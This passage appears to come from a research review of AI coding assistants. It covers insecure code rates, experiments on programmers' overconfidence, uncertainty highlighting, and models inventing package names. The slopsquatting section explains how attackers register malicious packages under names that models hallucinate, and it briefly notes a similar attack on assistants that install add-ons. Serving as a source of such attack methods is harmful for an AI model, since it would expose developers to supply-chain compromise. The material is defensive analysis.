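The mismatch also appeared in July 2025, when the four flaws averaged 48% but the headline figure was 55%. In July 2026, Veracode reported averages of 51% for models specialised in coding and 52% for general-purpose models, and no weighted average of the two can equal 56%.

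One possible explanation is that the breakdowns cover every model tested since the series began, while the October headline figure covers only the 18 on the leaderboard. Veracode had tested more than 150 models by spring 2026 and added 11 in July. If 18 new models raised the average pass rate for cross-site scripting from 15% across about 160 earlier models to 18% overall, they would have to pass about 45% of those tasks. The same calculation gives the new models pass rates of about 90% for SQL injection, 91% for cryptography and 18% for log injection. These four rates average 61%, very close to the headline figure.

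This could be a coincidence. July's figures are rounded, which could shift the result by several points, and the explanation doesn't account for the mismatch in July 2025. But if the explanation is right, the newest models have become much better at avoiding cross-site scripting, and the published 18% reflects little of that improvement. If the 18% is instead the average for the 18 new models, the headline is hard to justify. Results for each model and flaw would show which reading is correct.

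The trend is clearer within individual developers' models. In October 2025, Veracode measured 49% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and a year later Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73%. Sampling error could explain a difference of about 15 points between two scores on 80 tasks, but not this 24-point gain. Unless the tasks or settings changed, Anthropic's large models improved.

OpenAI's scores have gone up and down. GPT-4.1 scored 59% and GPT-5 scored 70%, but Veracode found GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 no better than GPT-4.1. GPT-5.5 then scored 68% and GPT-6-Sol 73%. OpenAI was already at roughly today's best level in 2025, and Anthropic has now caught up. Vonk reports that the lowest scores on the October leaderboard were still between 44 and 50%.

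Veracode also has a commercial interest in the results. It recommends its own products in its announcements, and according to Vonk, it concluded in its October post that a mid-priced model with Veracode's scanner is safer than a top model without one. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and Veracode did publish an improvement that makes its products look slightly less necessary. Vonk reports that Veracode also acknowledged that the improvement was uneven. But Veracode designs the tasks, supplies the scanner and decides what to publish, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

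### Code that works and is secure

Code that does nothing can pass a test that checks only for flaws. For example, code that never runs the requested database query can't create an SQL injection. Veracode checked a small sample by hand and found such cases extremely rare, but a stronger test would require each program to both work as requested and avoid the flaw.

*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study that did this for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report gave the models 200 tasks from two existing benchmarks. CyberSecEval tests short pieces of code, while SusVibes places the model inside an open-source project that once had a real vulnerability. Checkmarx, another company that sells security tools, paid for the study and said it had no influence on the design or the conclusions.

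The models solved 83 to 95% of the tasks, but only 24 to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw, so roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the working programs were insecure. On one of the benchmarks, the model with the most correct code ranked last for security.

These rates are lower than Veracode's, but the tasks were different. SusVibes uses tasks where human programmers had already made a serious mistake. The tasks are therefore probably harder than average, and a low score doesn't show that the models are worse than people.

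Kabanov also compared model generations, using 2023 CyberSecEval results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The earlier models had solved 44 to 61% of the tasks. Lagonsin reports that security didn't keep pace but gives no matching security figures for the older models, so the size of any improvement is unclear.

Veracode's test leaves open whether missing context causes the flaws. In SusVibes, models work inside a whole project and can look up where a value comes from. They still produced many insecure programs, so missing context can't be the only cause. In several cases that Kabanov examined, a model's planning notes included the correct defence, but the code it then wrote was vulnerable. The models could also often identify the right defence when asked directly.

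Kabanov tried several ways to close this gap:

- Telling the model to follow good security practice raised the share of answers that were both working and secure by only 1 to 8 percentage points on the SusVibes tasks.
- Asking it to reason harder didn't improve security, and it halved the number of working solutions.
- Having it list the likely attacks before writing any code raised the share of working and secure answers to between 43 and 49%.
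- Adding a separate security review afterwards raised the share to between 47 and 56%.

The extra steps made the code four to five times as expensive to generate, and about half the tasks still didn't result in a working, secure program.

Kabanov's result for harder reasoning seems to conflict with Veracode's. In July 2026, Veracode reported an average of 56% for models that reason before answering and 51% for those that don't. In 2025, it had found a larger gap between GPT-5, at 70%, and its version without reasoning, at 52%. But Veracode compared different models, which may also differ in their training, whereas Kabanov asked the same models to reason more. Longer reasoning may help little unless it is about security. The better results from listing attacks and reviewing the code fit that explanation, although both steps also gave the models more computing time.

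## 2022 to 2024: The first experiments on programmers' trust

A scanner checks code as the model wrote it. But a programmer may edit a suggestion, reject it or paste it in without much thought, so the finished program can be safer or less safe than the raw output. In 2022, researchers began to run experiments on programmers as well as models.

### Insecure code and confident programmers

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people five short programming tasks, each with a well-known security trap. They randomly assigned 33 people to work with an AI assistant and 14 to work without one. Both groups could search the web. Participants with the assistant typed prompts for a Codex model in a panel next to the editor and copied what they wanted from its answers. *HiLDe* (2025), whose design borrows from this experiment, misdescribes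 the assistant as GitHub Copilot.

Two raters checked every answer by hand. The table gives the share of answers in which they found no security mistakes.

| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open only files inside one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
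| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

From screen recordings, the researchers judged that the assistant contributed to at least half of the assisted group's mistakes of each kind. In the folder task, its code often checked only whether the file's path began with `/safedir`. A path such as `/safedir/../secrets` passes that check but leads outside the folder. In the database task, its code tended to insert the visitor's input directly into the query, and 36% of the assisted answers were open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the unassisted ones.

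Perry and colleagues concluded that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code", but the statistical evidence is weaker than that suggests. On the SQL injection task, 12 of the 33 people with the assistant wrote vulnerable code, compared with one of the 14 without it, a group so small that each person counts for seven percentage points. Several such differences were statistically significant on their own, but no task showed a significant difference after the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds and for testing five tasks. For all the tasks together, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect) was 0.056, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks, so the effect is probably real for these people and this model, but its size is very uncertain.

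The finding about confidence became at least as well known. On every task, participants with the assistant gave their own answers higher average security ratings than participants without it. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without. However, the published percentages imply that only two people in the unassisted group wrote insecure encryption code, so the 2.0 is an average of two ratings.

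Within the assisted group, people who trusted the assistant more tended to write less secure code. In the folder task, participants with insecure answers rated their trust in it at 4.0, while those with secure answers rated it at 1.5. In the signing task, the ratings were 3.53 and 1.0, but the 1.0 comes from the only assisted participant who signed the message securely.

Those ratings measure stated trust. Perry and colleagues also measured reliance, by counting how often participants copied the assistant's output. In the database task, people without security experience copied 25% of outputs and those with experience copied 7%. In the signing task, the figures were 15% and 17%. Nobody copied anything in the C task, partly because the model kept answering in JavaScript or Go.

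Copying alone can't show whether trust was calibrated, because the researchers labelled only the finished answers as secure or insecure, not the assistant's outputs. They found that 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced, which suggests that few of its outputs were safe to use unchanged and that rejecting them was usually right. The researchers released their logs, so someone could label the outputs and calculate how well people told safe ones from unsafe ones.

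The participants weren't typical users of these tools either. Two-thirds were undergraduates and only 15% were professionals, and nobody's job depended on the code.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Three months before Perry and colleagues posted their paper, *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) reported a more reassuring result. The researchers gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C. Half of the students received suggestions in the editor from a smaller Codex model. The researchers found that the assisted group's rate of serious security bugs was less than 10% above the other group's, which was the limit they had set out to test.

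The 10% was a tolerance the researchers chose because medical trials often use it. The actual difference could have been anything below 10%, but *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) summarises the result as 10% more bugs. Of the assisted students' bugs, 63% began in code they had typed themselves and 36% in suggestions they had accepted.

The two experiments differed in almost everything, including the model, the language and the time allowed, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Perry and colleagues found no clear harm in their own C task.

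*A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2023) describes its experiment as a "non-exact replication" of both earlier experiments. Each of the 25 participants, mostly graduate students, worked on one problem in C with Copilot and another without it. Two reviewers scored each answer from 0 to 100 based on how many of the possible flaws it avoided. Of the 17 people with working answers to both problems, eight wrote more secure code with Copilot and nine without it. The average scores were 65.2 with Copilot and 66.3 without it. Copilot users did better on the harder problem, but neither problem had more than 20 working answers, split between two groups, so that difference could easily be chance.

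In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) hired 44 freelance developers to write two Java programs each, one of them with Copilot running on GPT-4o. One program had to open an encrypted connection, and the other had to obtain permission to read a Gmail inbox. Of the 22 developers who used Copilot for the Gmail program, 20 got it working, compared with 10 of the 22 who wrote it without Copilot. Copilot had no significant effect on security. However, none of the programs the researchers reviewed was fully secure, with or without Copilot, so the study is weak evidence on whether Copilot could make security worse.

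The study provides more evidence about confidence. Participants agreed that they had solved the task securely in 31 of 44 cases with Copilot and in 31 of 44 without it. Most were wrong about their code either way, which makes it harder to attribute their overconfidence to Copilot. Only two participants deliberately asked Copilot about security, although the researchers had told everyone that security would be assessed.

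None of these later experiments used Perry and colleagues' own tasks with a newer model, so they neither confirm nor refute the original finding. There is only weak evidence that assistants in general make people write less secure code and feel more confident.

### What developers based their trust on

Security experiments don't explain why developers accept suggestions in ordinary work. In *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) asked 17 developers at a large technology company, all of whom had used Copilot, to spend a week noting moments when their tool pleased, disappointed or surprised them. The researchers then interviewed them about those moments in July and August 2022.

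The developers trusted a tool if it saved them time, served their own goals and worked in a way they approved of, for example in how it handled private data. They trusted it less when mistakes would be costly or the task was unusual. Trust therefore depended on more than whether the code was correct. One developer trusted Copilot even when its code might not run, because the code was easy to fix. Another worried about losing their "programming muscles" because the suggestions were good.

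Developers also said that nothing showed them which kinds of task a tool handled well, so they had to learn its limits by trial and error. One said that it took three good suggestions to build trust and a single bad one to lose it. After some unhelpful multi-line suggestions, the same developer stopped reading multi-line suggestions, which would be under-reliance if later ones were good.

The tools also did not show whether a particular suggestion was sound. One developer spent half an hour finding an extra bracket in a long block of code. Another had to search the documentation because Copilot had used outdated fields and hallucinated others. Developers wanted a way to tell the tool what they were trying to do and when they wanted help.

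The researchers then showed mock-ups of possible signals to 12 other developers. One displayed a confidence score for the whole suggestion, another highlighted individual tokens in which the model had low confidence, and a third showed how familiar the model was with the kind of code in the file. Several participants said these signals would help them decide where to look. One pointed out that a suggestion with 20% confidence could still be useful if it needed only a few changes, and another feared that people would accept or reject code on the score alone.

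All of this evidence is about the trust developers reported. Wang and colleagues didn't check whether the developers accepted the right suggestions, and the mock-ups weren't functional, so nobody could rely on them.

### Two ways to highlight doubtful code

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, built working highlights for AI-generated code and tested them on 30 programmers at a large US technology company. Each programmer corrected Codex's answers to three easy LeetCode problems, with up to ten minutes for each. One answer had no highlights, one had highlights on the model's least probable tokens, and one had highlights on the tokens a programmer was most likely to edit. The researchers randomised the order of the problems and which version each one got.

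At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far. For the probability highlights, the researchers marked every token that Codex had given a probability below 0.694.

For the edit highlights, nine other programmers first corrected the same three answers, with six people working on each. The researchers estimated the probability that someone would edit a token as the share of those six who had changed it, deleted it or turned it into a comment. They highlighted any token that at least four of the six had edited. They chose each method's cut-off so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of text (205 and 203 characters).

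One problem was to write a number in base 7. Codex's answer had a stray `0` that appeared in every result. The edit method highlighted only that `0`, while the probability method highlighted ordinary words that were correct, such as `if`, `else` and `return`.

Before the experiment, the researchers registered nine hypotheses, each predicting that the type of highlighting would affect one measure. Registering them in advance prevents anyone from choosing the measure with the most favorable result afterwards.

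| Measure | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edit | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 0.002 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% | 0.145 |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 | 0.009 |
| Tokens kept, overall | 79% | 80% | 75% | 0.164 |
| Tokens kept, highlighted / not highlighted | – / 79% | 74% / 81% | 35% / 87% | below 0.001 |
| Mental effort (0 to 100) | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 | 0.228 |
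| Usefulness of the code (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0.679 |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 | below 0.001 |
| Rank (1 is best) | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.068 |

People worked faster with the edit highlights than with the probability highlights, and typed less than with no highlights. They also worked faster with the edit highlights than with no highlights, but that difference was not quite statistically significant. The time limit may have hidden part of it, since 70% of participants ran out of time with no highlights or with probability highlights, compared with 44% with edit highlights. The difference in tests passed looks large but could be due to chance, so the experiment didn't establish that either kind of highlight leads to more correct code.

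### Why only one kind helped

A token's probability reflects how many other ways the model could have continued. When Codex names a new variable, dozens of names would work, so each has a low probability even though none is a mistake. A model can also give a high probability to something wrong. On a problem about prime factors, Codex's answer used the wrong function name and syntax that doesn't exist in Python, and the probability highlights didn't mark either error.

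Vasconcelos and colleagues also tested whether highlights work simply by drawing attention, wherever they are, by comparing the same tokens with and without highlights. Participants kept 54% of the tokens that six earlier programmers had mostly edited when those tokens had no highlights, and 35% when they did. For the low-probability tokens, the figures were 77% and 74%, so highlighting code that looked fine changed very little.

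These figures also allow a rough test of calibrated trust, the difference between how much correct and how much wrong code people accept. If the tokens that most of the earlier programmers edited count as wrong and all the others as correct, participants with edit highlights kept 87% of the correct tokens and 35% of the wrong ones, a gap of 52 points. Without highlights, they kept about 87% of the correct tokens (calculated from the overall average) and 54% of the wrong ones, a gap of about 33 points. The highlights seem to have made people change more of the wrong code without making them warier of the rest. This is the best evidence from this period that a flag can calibrate trust, but it covers parts of programs, not decisions to accept or reject a whole one. Every answer contained a mistake, so nobody had the chance to reject a correct one.

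The edit highlights drew on corrections that six people had already made to the same code, so they were close to an answer key, which no real tool would have. The experiment therefore shows what very good flags could do, but not whether anyone can build them. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested training a model on the edits that users of tools like Copilot make. Such a model would probably miss mistakes that users don't notice, and it could flag code that they change only for taste, such as variable names.

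Highlights can't mark missing code. In the base 7 problem, deleting the stray `0` was enough to pass all the tests, but the program still failed in one unusual case. Three of the nine people with edit highlights submitted that version, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with two of the eleven without highlights, after 7.5 minutes. The numbers are too small to show that the highlights caused over-reliance, but several participants said they had assumed unmarked code was correct.

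### What programmers asked for

Even the edit highlights got only a neutral rating for usefulness. Participants often didn't know what to do about a highlighted token and wanted the tool to explain what might be wrong with it. When they looked at mock-ups of other designs, most disliked a single score for the whole program because it didn't help them find the mistake, and almost all rejected exact percentages. Some preferred darker and lighter shading, or highlights on a line or block instead of a token. Participants wanted to set the sensitivity themselves and didn't want highlights that kept changing as they typed.

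People's stated preferences are not a reliable guide to what works. Some of the developers who spoke to Wang and colleagues liked the idea of highlighting low-confidence tokens, and one explained how it would direct their review. But when Vasconcelos and colleagues tested such highlights with programmers, they found no benefit on any measure.

### The view at the end of 2024

By then, many researchers believed that AI assistants produced insecure code and gave programmers false confidence in it. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) cites a 2024 review of 19 studies that found broad agreement that the code was insecure, and repeats Perry and colleagues' finding as evidence of false confidence. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* was more cautious and contrasted Perry and colleagues' result with Sandoval and colleagues'. Many tests had found flaws in models'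 output, but the claim about false confidence rested mainly on one experiment with 47 people.

The error rates in that experiment come from Codex, which newer models have long since surpassed. Codex's tendency to answer in the wrong language affected the C results, and the models in Veracode's recent tests usually avoided SQL injection. Wang and colleagues conducted their interviews when Copilot mainly completed code in the editor, and they note that it has since gained a chat assistant and other features. A developer who now receives a finished, tested change from an agent faces a different decision from one who is offered a completion in the editor.

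The results on highlighting also depend partly on Codex. Its mistakes on easy problems were often obvious, so six programmers could find most of them in a few minutes. Newer models rarely fail on such short problems, and their mistakes are probably harder to spot, which would make highlights based on people's edits less useful. The problem with token probabilities is less specific to Codex, since any model can choose among many good names for a variable. Researchers have since tested whether other measures of confidence predict errors better in newer models.

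## 2023 to 2026: Packages that do not exist

Invented package names are among the easiest hallucinations to count, because the main public registries, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, list every package they hold. Researchers can collect the package names in a model's answers and count the ones missing from the registry.

### Why an invented name is a security risk

The command `pip install` followed by a name downloads whatever package PyPI holds under that name. If nobody has registered the name, the command fails. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a new user's first upload. An attacker can ask a popular model for code, note the packages it invents, and upload malicious packages under the same names. Anyone who later gets one of those names from the model and installs the package may run the attacker's code.

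Attackers had long done something similar with misspelled names of popular packages. According to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined "slopsquatting" for the version that relies on AI models, and Andrew Nesbitt popularised it.

Running the code does not protect against invented package names. If an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and an agent sees no error to correct. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) demonstrated the same kind of attack on personal AI assistants that install add-ons.

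### The 2024 baseline

In 2023, the security researcher Bar Lanyado reported that more than a fifth of the packages GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recommended did not exist. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), the first large study, found much lower rates for the same two models. It tested three GPT models and 13 open ones. Half of the requests came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The other half were coding tasks that a Llama 2 model wrote from descriptions of popular packages. Fourteen models answered 19,200 requests each in Python and JavaScript, and the other two answered only the Python requests, for a total of 576,000 answers.

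The names in a program's import lines do not always match the names of the packages it needs. Python code that uses the image library Pillow, for example, contains the line `import PIL`, so a researcher who relies on import lines can mistake a real package for an invented one. Spracklen and colleagues instead collected names from install commands, which appeared in only 7% of the output. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and, separately, which packages would help with the original request. They then compared the names with lists of every package on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

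The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The table shows the mention-level rates for the GPT models and for the open models with the lowest and highest rates across both languages.

| Model | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.59% | 4.00% |
| GPT-4 | 4.05% | 5.29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.76% | 8.65% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 14.31% | 14.93% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.12% | 35.71% |

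The average hallucination rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. Spracklen and colleagues give 3.59% as the lowest overall rate, but that is GPT-4 Turbo's rate for Python alone. Its rate for both languages together was about 3.8%.

The method could have made these figures too low or too high. If someone had already registered an invented name, it counted as real, which is why Spracklen and colleagues call their rates a lower bound. Their instructions for the second question also required the answer to begin with a package name, even if the task needed no package. A model might then name `json`, which comes with Python and needs no installation. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that earlier methods count such modules as inventions. In their own tests of small open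 models, this raised the Python rate by up to 9.4 percentage points. The error is probably smaller for the GPT models, whose entire Python rate was below 6%.

### Repeated names and temperature

An invented package name is most useful to an attacker if the model produces it again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had led to an invented name and sent each one ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% reappeared every time and 39% never did. An attacker could therefore repeat requests to find many names that the model invents consistently.

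Part of that consistency may come from the temperature setting. In the main experiment, the open models answered the questions about packages at a temperature of 0.01, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. If the reruns also used 0.01, people whose tools run at the more common 0.7 to 1 would see less repetition.

Models also invented more packages at higher temperatures. The GPT models' rates rose only slightly between temperatures of 0 and 1, but at the maximum of 2 they reached 8.9% for GPT-4 and 31.8% for GPT-3.5. Open models accept temperatures up to 5, and at the highest settings they named more invented packages than real ones.

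Lowering the temperature doesn't eliminate invented package names. When Spracklen and colleagues stopped the models from choosing improbable tokens, the rate of invented names rose slightly. An invented name can be a model's most probable answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly found that Codex gave high probabilities to some of its mistakes.

Only 13% of the invented Python names were within one or two characters of a real package's name, while 49% differed by six or more. About 9% were real JavaScript packages, so the models had apparently confused the two languages. Less than 1% were packages that had once been on PyPI but had since disappeared. Of the distinct invented names, 81% appeared in only one model's output.

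Hallucination rates were about 10% higher for questions and packages that became popular in 2023 than for older ones. The models' training data probably contained little or nothing about the newest packages.

### The same requests in 2026

Churilov repeated the test in April 2026 with five newer models. The procedure, in the version published in November 2026, had five steps.

1. Each model answered the same 39,969 requests once. Five answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were missing, which left 199,840.
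2. A program extracted package names from install commands and import lines.
3. Filters removed fragments of text, modules that come with the language, names that the registries' rules forbid, and import names of real packages, such as `PIL`.
4. In November, Churilov looked up each remaining name in the live registry, using two methods on each of two days. A name counted as absent only if all four lookups failed to find it.
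5. If a package did exist, its creation date decided the matter. A package that someone had created after the model named it still counted as an invention.

The last column below is calculated from the refusal rate and the generation-level rate.

| Model | Refusals | Share of mentions | Share of all answers | Share of answers that were not refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
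| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.0% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks last by mentions but first by answers, mainly because of its refusals. Without them, it would rank third of five by answers. It also named fewer packages per answer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (about 0.7 compared with 1.1, excluding refusals), so each invented package made up a larger share of its mentions. Its lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 by answers was not statistically significant.

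Some of the refusals may have been correct answers. Churilov counted an empty reply or the word "none" as a refusal, but Spracklen and colleagues had told their models to reply "None" to questions that needed no code, and Churilov may have kept that instruction.

### How the correction changed the rates

Churilov's rescoring cut every model's rate by about a fifth and reduced the number of mentions counted as invented packages across the five models from 7,955 to 6,363. Import names of real packages made up 57% of the mentions removed. Most of the others were names that no registry would accept or packages that already existed when the model named them.

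For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions removed, 189 were import names, 51 belonged to existing packages and 44 broke the naming rules. The other 12 were 11 uncertain cases and one variant spelling.

Some correct imports of rarer packages are probably still counted as inventions, because the list that matches import names to packages covers only about 1,157 common names. A name also stayed flagged as invented if it appeared even once in an install command. That is reasonable, because `pip install` fetches the package with that exact name, even if the intended package has a different name.

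### Whether newer models invent less

Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are about level with the best commercial models of 2024. The newer models' uncorrected range of 4.6 to 6.1% shows no overall improvement on the 2024 average of 5.2%. Their corrected range of 3.63 to 5.02% is slightly lower, but it is less comparable because Spracklen and colleagues did not correct their figures in the same way.

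Even that comparison is rough, because the two studies collected names differently. Asking a model to list packages produces many more names than extracting them from its code. GPT-4 Turbo named more than three packages per request in 2024, while the 2026 models averaged fewer than one. It isn't clear whether the extra names would raise or lower the rate.

The choice of models also makes progress harder to see. The commercial models tested in 2024 included OpenAI's best, whereas GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are small and cheap. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since Haiku did better than the larger Sonnet. Churilov had attributed this to Haiku's extra reasoning, but withdrew the explanation after finding that neither model had used any. The test also came before Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, which did best in Veracode's October security test.

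Two other factors favour the newer models. The reused requests may have contaminated their training data, and the "recent" requests concern packages and questions from 2023, which years of later training data may cover. Even so, the recent requests produced more invented packages than the older ones, at 3.1% against 2.3% for Stack Overflow questions and 5.4% against 4.8% for tasks based on package descriptions. Today's users also ask about packages from 2026, for which rates may well be higher.

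The clearest change is among open models, whose weights are public. In 2024 they invented packages about four times as often as commercial models, but in 2026 the open model DeepSeek V3.2 ranked in the middle of the group tested. This comparison is more reliable because each study used one method for both kinds of model. However, the 2026 result covers only one open model, and DeepSeek's service sometimes reported a later version during the test. Most of the open models in the 2024 study had no more than 34 billion parameters, and small models may still invent packages as often as they did then.

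### Python and JavaScript

The two languages have different rates, which the overall rates don't show. The 2024 range below covers the three GPT models, and the 2026 range covers all five newer models after correction.

| Language | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.59–5.76% | 4.38–5.95% |
| JavaScript | 4.00–8.65% | 1.67–2.93% |

Python shows no improvement, even though the correction lowered only the newer figures. JavaScript looks much better, and the correction can't explain all of the difference. Corrections for import names affected only Python. Even if every other correction had been to a JavaScript name, which is unlikely, the uncorrected JavaScript rates would be about 3 to 4.5%. That is still below the rates for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, though not clearly below GPT-4 Turbo's.

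In 2024, every GPT model invented more packages in JavaScript than in Python, but in 2026 all five models invented more in Python. Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's naming conventions better than Python's, where package names follow several styles and often differ from import names.

Another study, *Importing Phantoms* (January 2025), casts doubt on whether the models changed. It reported results for 11 models, mostly from 2024. The researchers combined 13 tasks with seven ways of asking and sent each combination five times, so each model received 455 requests per language. Nine of the 11 models did worse in Python than in JavaScript. On average, 23.1% of Python requests led to at least one invented package, compared with 14.7% for JavaScript. GPT-4o's rates were 3.5% and 1.8%.

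Python was therefore already the worse language in that study, which used models from about the same period as Spracklen and colleagues' baseline. *Importing Phantoms* took package names from import lines, and Churilov took them from import lines and install commands, while Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked for lists of packages. This difference in method probably explains at least part of the reversal, and it makes even the size of the JavaScript improvement uncertain.

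*Importing Phantoms* also found lower rates in larger models and in models with higher HumanEval scores. Individual rates ranged from 0.22%, or one request in 455, to 46.15%. But the study used only 13 tasks, some of which involved obscure or fictional products.

### Names that several models invent

A package name that several models invent is more useful to an attacker, because one malicious package can reach users of different products. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, 88 in Python and 16 in JavaScript. These were less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but accounted for 42% of all mentions of invented names.

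The differences between models are also less certain than the number of mentions suggests. The significance tests treat every mention as independent, but a model that has learned one wrong package name can repeat it across dozens of similar requests.

Just over half of the shared names were one character away from a real package. Others probably come from common sources or habits. For example, the JavaScript framework Ember has a module, `@ember/service`, that a program can import but nobody can install separately, because it comes inside Ember's main package. A model that has seen many such imports can easily suggest installing it.

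npm reserves names beginning with `@ember/` for the Ember project, so nobody else can register that name. The security company Socket judged 12 of the 16 shared JavaScript names open to registration. PyPI's security team found that 41 of the more than 100 Python names on an earlier list were open. PyPI blocks some names and treats variants of a name, such as those with hyphens or underscores, as the same name. An attacker could therefore use only some of the shared names.

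### How often someone registers an invented name

Churilov planned to keep the list of shared names private but published it by mistake on 30 April 2026. It stayed public until November, which made it possible to compare registrations of published and unpublished names.

Over about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%). They registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others. The main comparison used similar names that four of the five models had invented. Among these, people had registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones. The 95% interval rules out publication raising the registration rate by more than 2.5 percentage points. However, there is little evidence of how many people saw the list beyond 20 downloads of one archive and one public copy of the repository. A list that attackers knew about could have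 a larger effect.

A registration isn't necessarily an attack. One of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed. Another was empty, and the publisher of a third package described it as a reservation. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of them to keep attackers out.

The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had been used for malware. npm had replaced 13 of the malicious packages with harmless placeholders. Those names exist in the registry, so they don't count towards the invention rate, even though no programmer should need them.

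Attackers use plausible names for malicious packages. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, reported that a campaign in August 2026 put nearly 800 malicious packages on npm in 48 hours. Loupia connects their names with AI hallucinations, but a name can be plausible without a model having invented it first.

Once someone has registered a package name, looking it up no longer reveals a problem. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tried to measure how much this matters. They gave a small Llama model 300 Python requests, about a third of them designed to provoke invented packages. They then checked the packages it named with a PyPI lookup and a classifier that used features such as the name and the number of maintainers. Together, the checks flagged 179 package mentions, half of them for names already on PyPI. They concluded that a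 lookup alone would have caught only the other half.

Much of this flagged code may have been right. In the study's own table, 36 of the 90 flags for existing names were for `pil` and 10 were for `faiss`, both of which real libraries use as import names. Four more names in the table are also import names, which brings the total to 54 flags. The system corrected import names only when the PyPI lookup failed, so it never corrected these. A lookup can't detect a name that an attacker has already registered, but this study doesn't show how often models suggest one.

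### Rust

Packages in the programming language Rust are called crates. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, gave six models 2,794 tasks and extracted 48,494 crate references from the answers. They could not find 10,779 of these, or 22.2%, in their list of real crates. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 16.2%, and Claude 4 Opus the highest, 26.9%.

The security risk is less direct than in Python, because naming a crate in a program does not download it. Rust's build tool fetches only the crates listed in a separate file, so a person or an agent must first add the name there.

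The rate is several times higher than the same Gemini model's in Churilov's test, but much of the difference could come from how missing names were counted. According to Zheng and colleagues, about 45% of the missing names were real modules in the wrong place. For example, `HashMap`, which stores pairs of values, is in Rust's standard library at `std::collections`. A program that writes `HashMap::new()` without importing `HashMap` won't compile. Under the definitions used here, that is an error rather than a hallucination, because `HashMap` exists and only the import line is missing.

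Some of these programs may not have contained even that error. For example, `HashMap::new()` is correct Rust after the line `use std::collections::HashMap;`, but the published rules for extracting crate names treat a word before `::` as a possible crate, with no stated exception for words the program has already imported. Half of the ten most frequent names also look like a standard Rust name with a stray "t" in front, which could be left over from a tab character after faulty text processing.

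A counting problem would also explain the study's most surprising results. Model size made almost no difference, with a rate of 20.4% for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 20.1% for one with 32 billion. Temperature made little difference either. The larger model's rate stayed between 20.7 and 21.1% from temperature 0 to 5. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models have seen too little Rust for size to help. But *Importing Phantoms* found that rates in Rust ranged from 0.2 to 43.1% of requests across models, and that larger models had lower rates. Until someone checks a sample of the missing names by hand, the 22% is better read as the share of references the program could not match than as the share the models invented.

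### Attempts to lower the rate

A lower rate of invented packages isn't always an improvement, because a model can achieve it by naming fewer packages or writing worse code. Spracklen and colleagues retrained two open models on package answers from their own experiment, with the invented packages removed. One DeepSeek model's rate fell from 16.1 to 2.7%, lower than any GPT model's, but its HumanEval score fell from 51.4 to 25.3%. CodeLlama's rate fell from 26.3 to 10.3%, and its HumanEval score from 19.6 to 16.4%.

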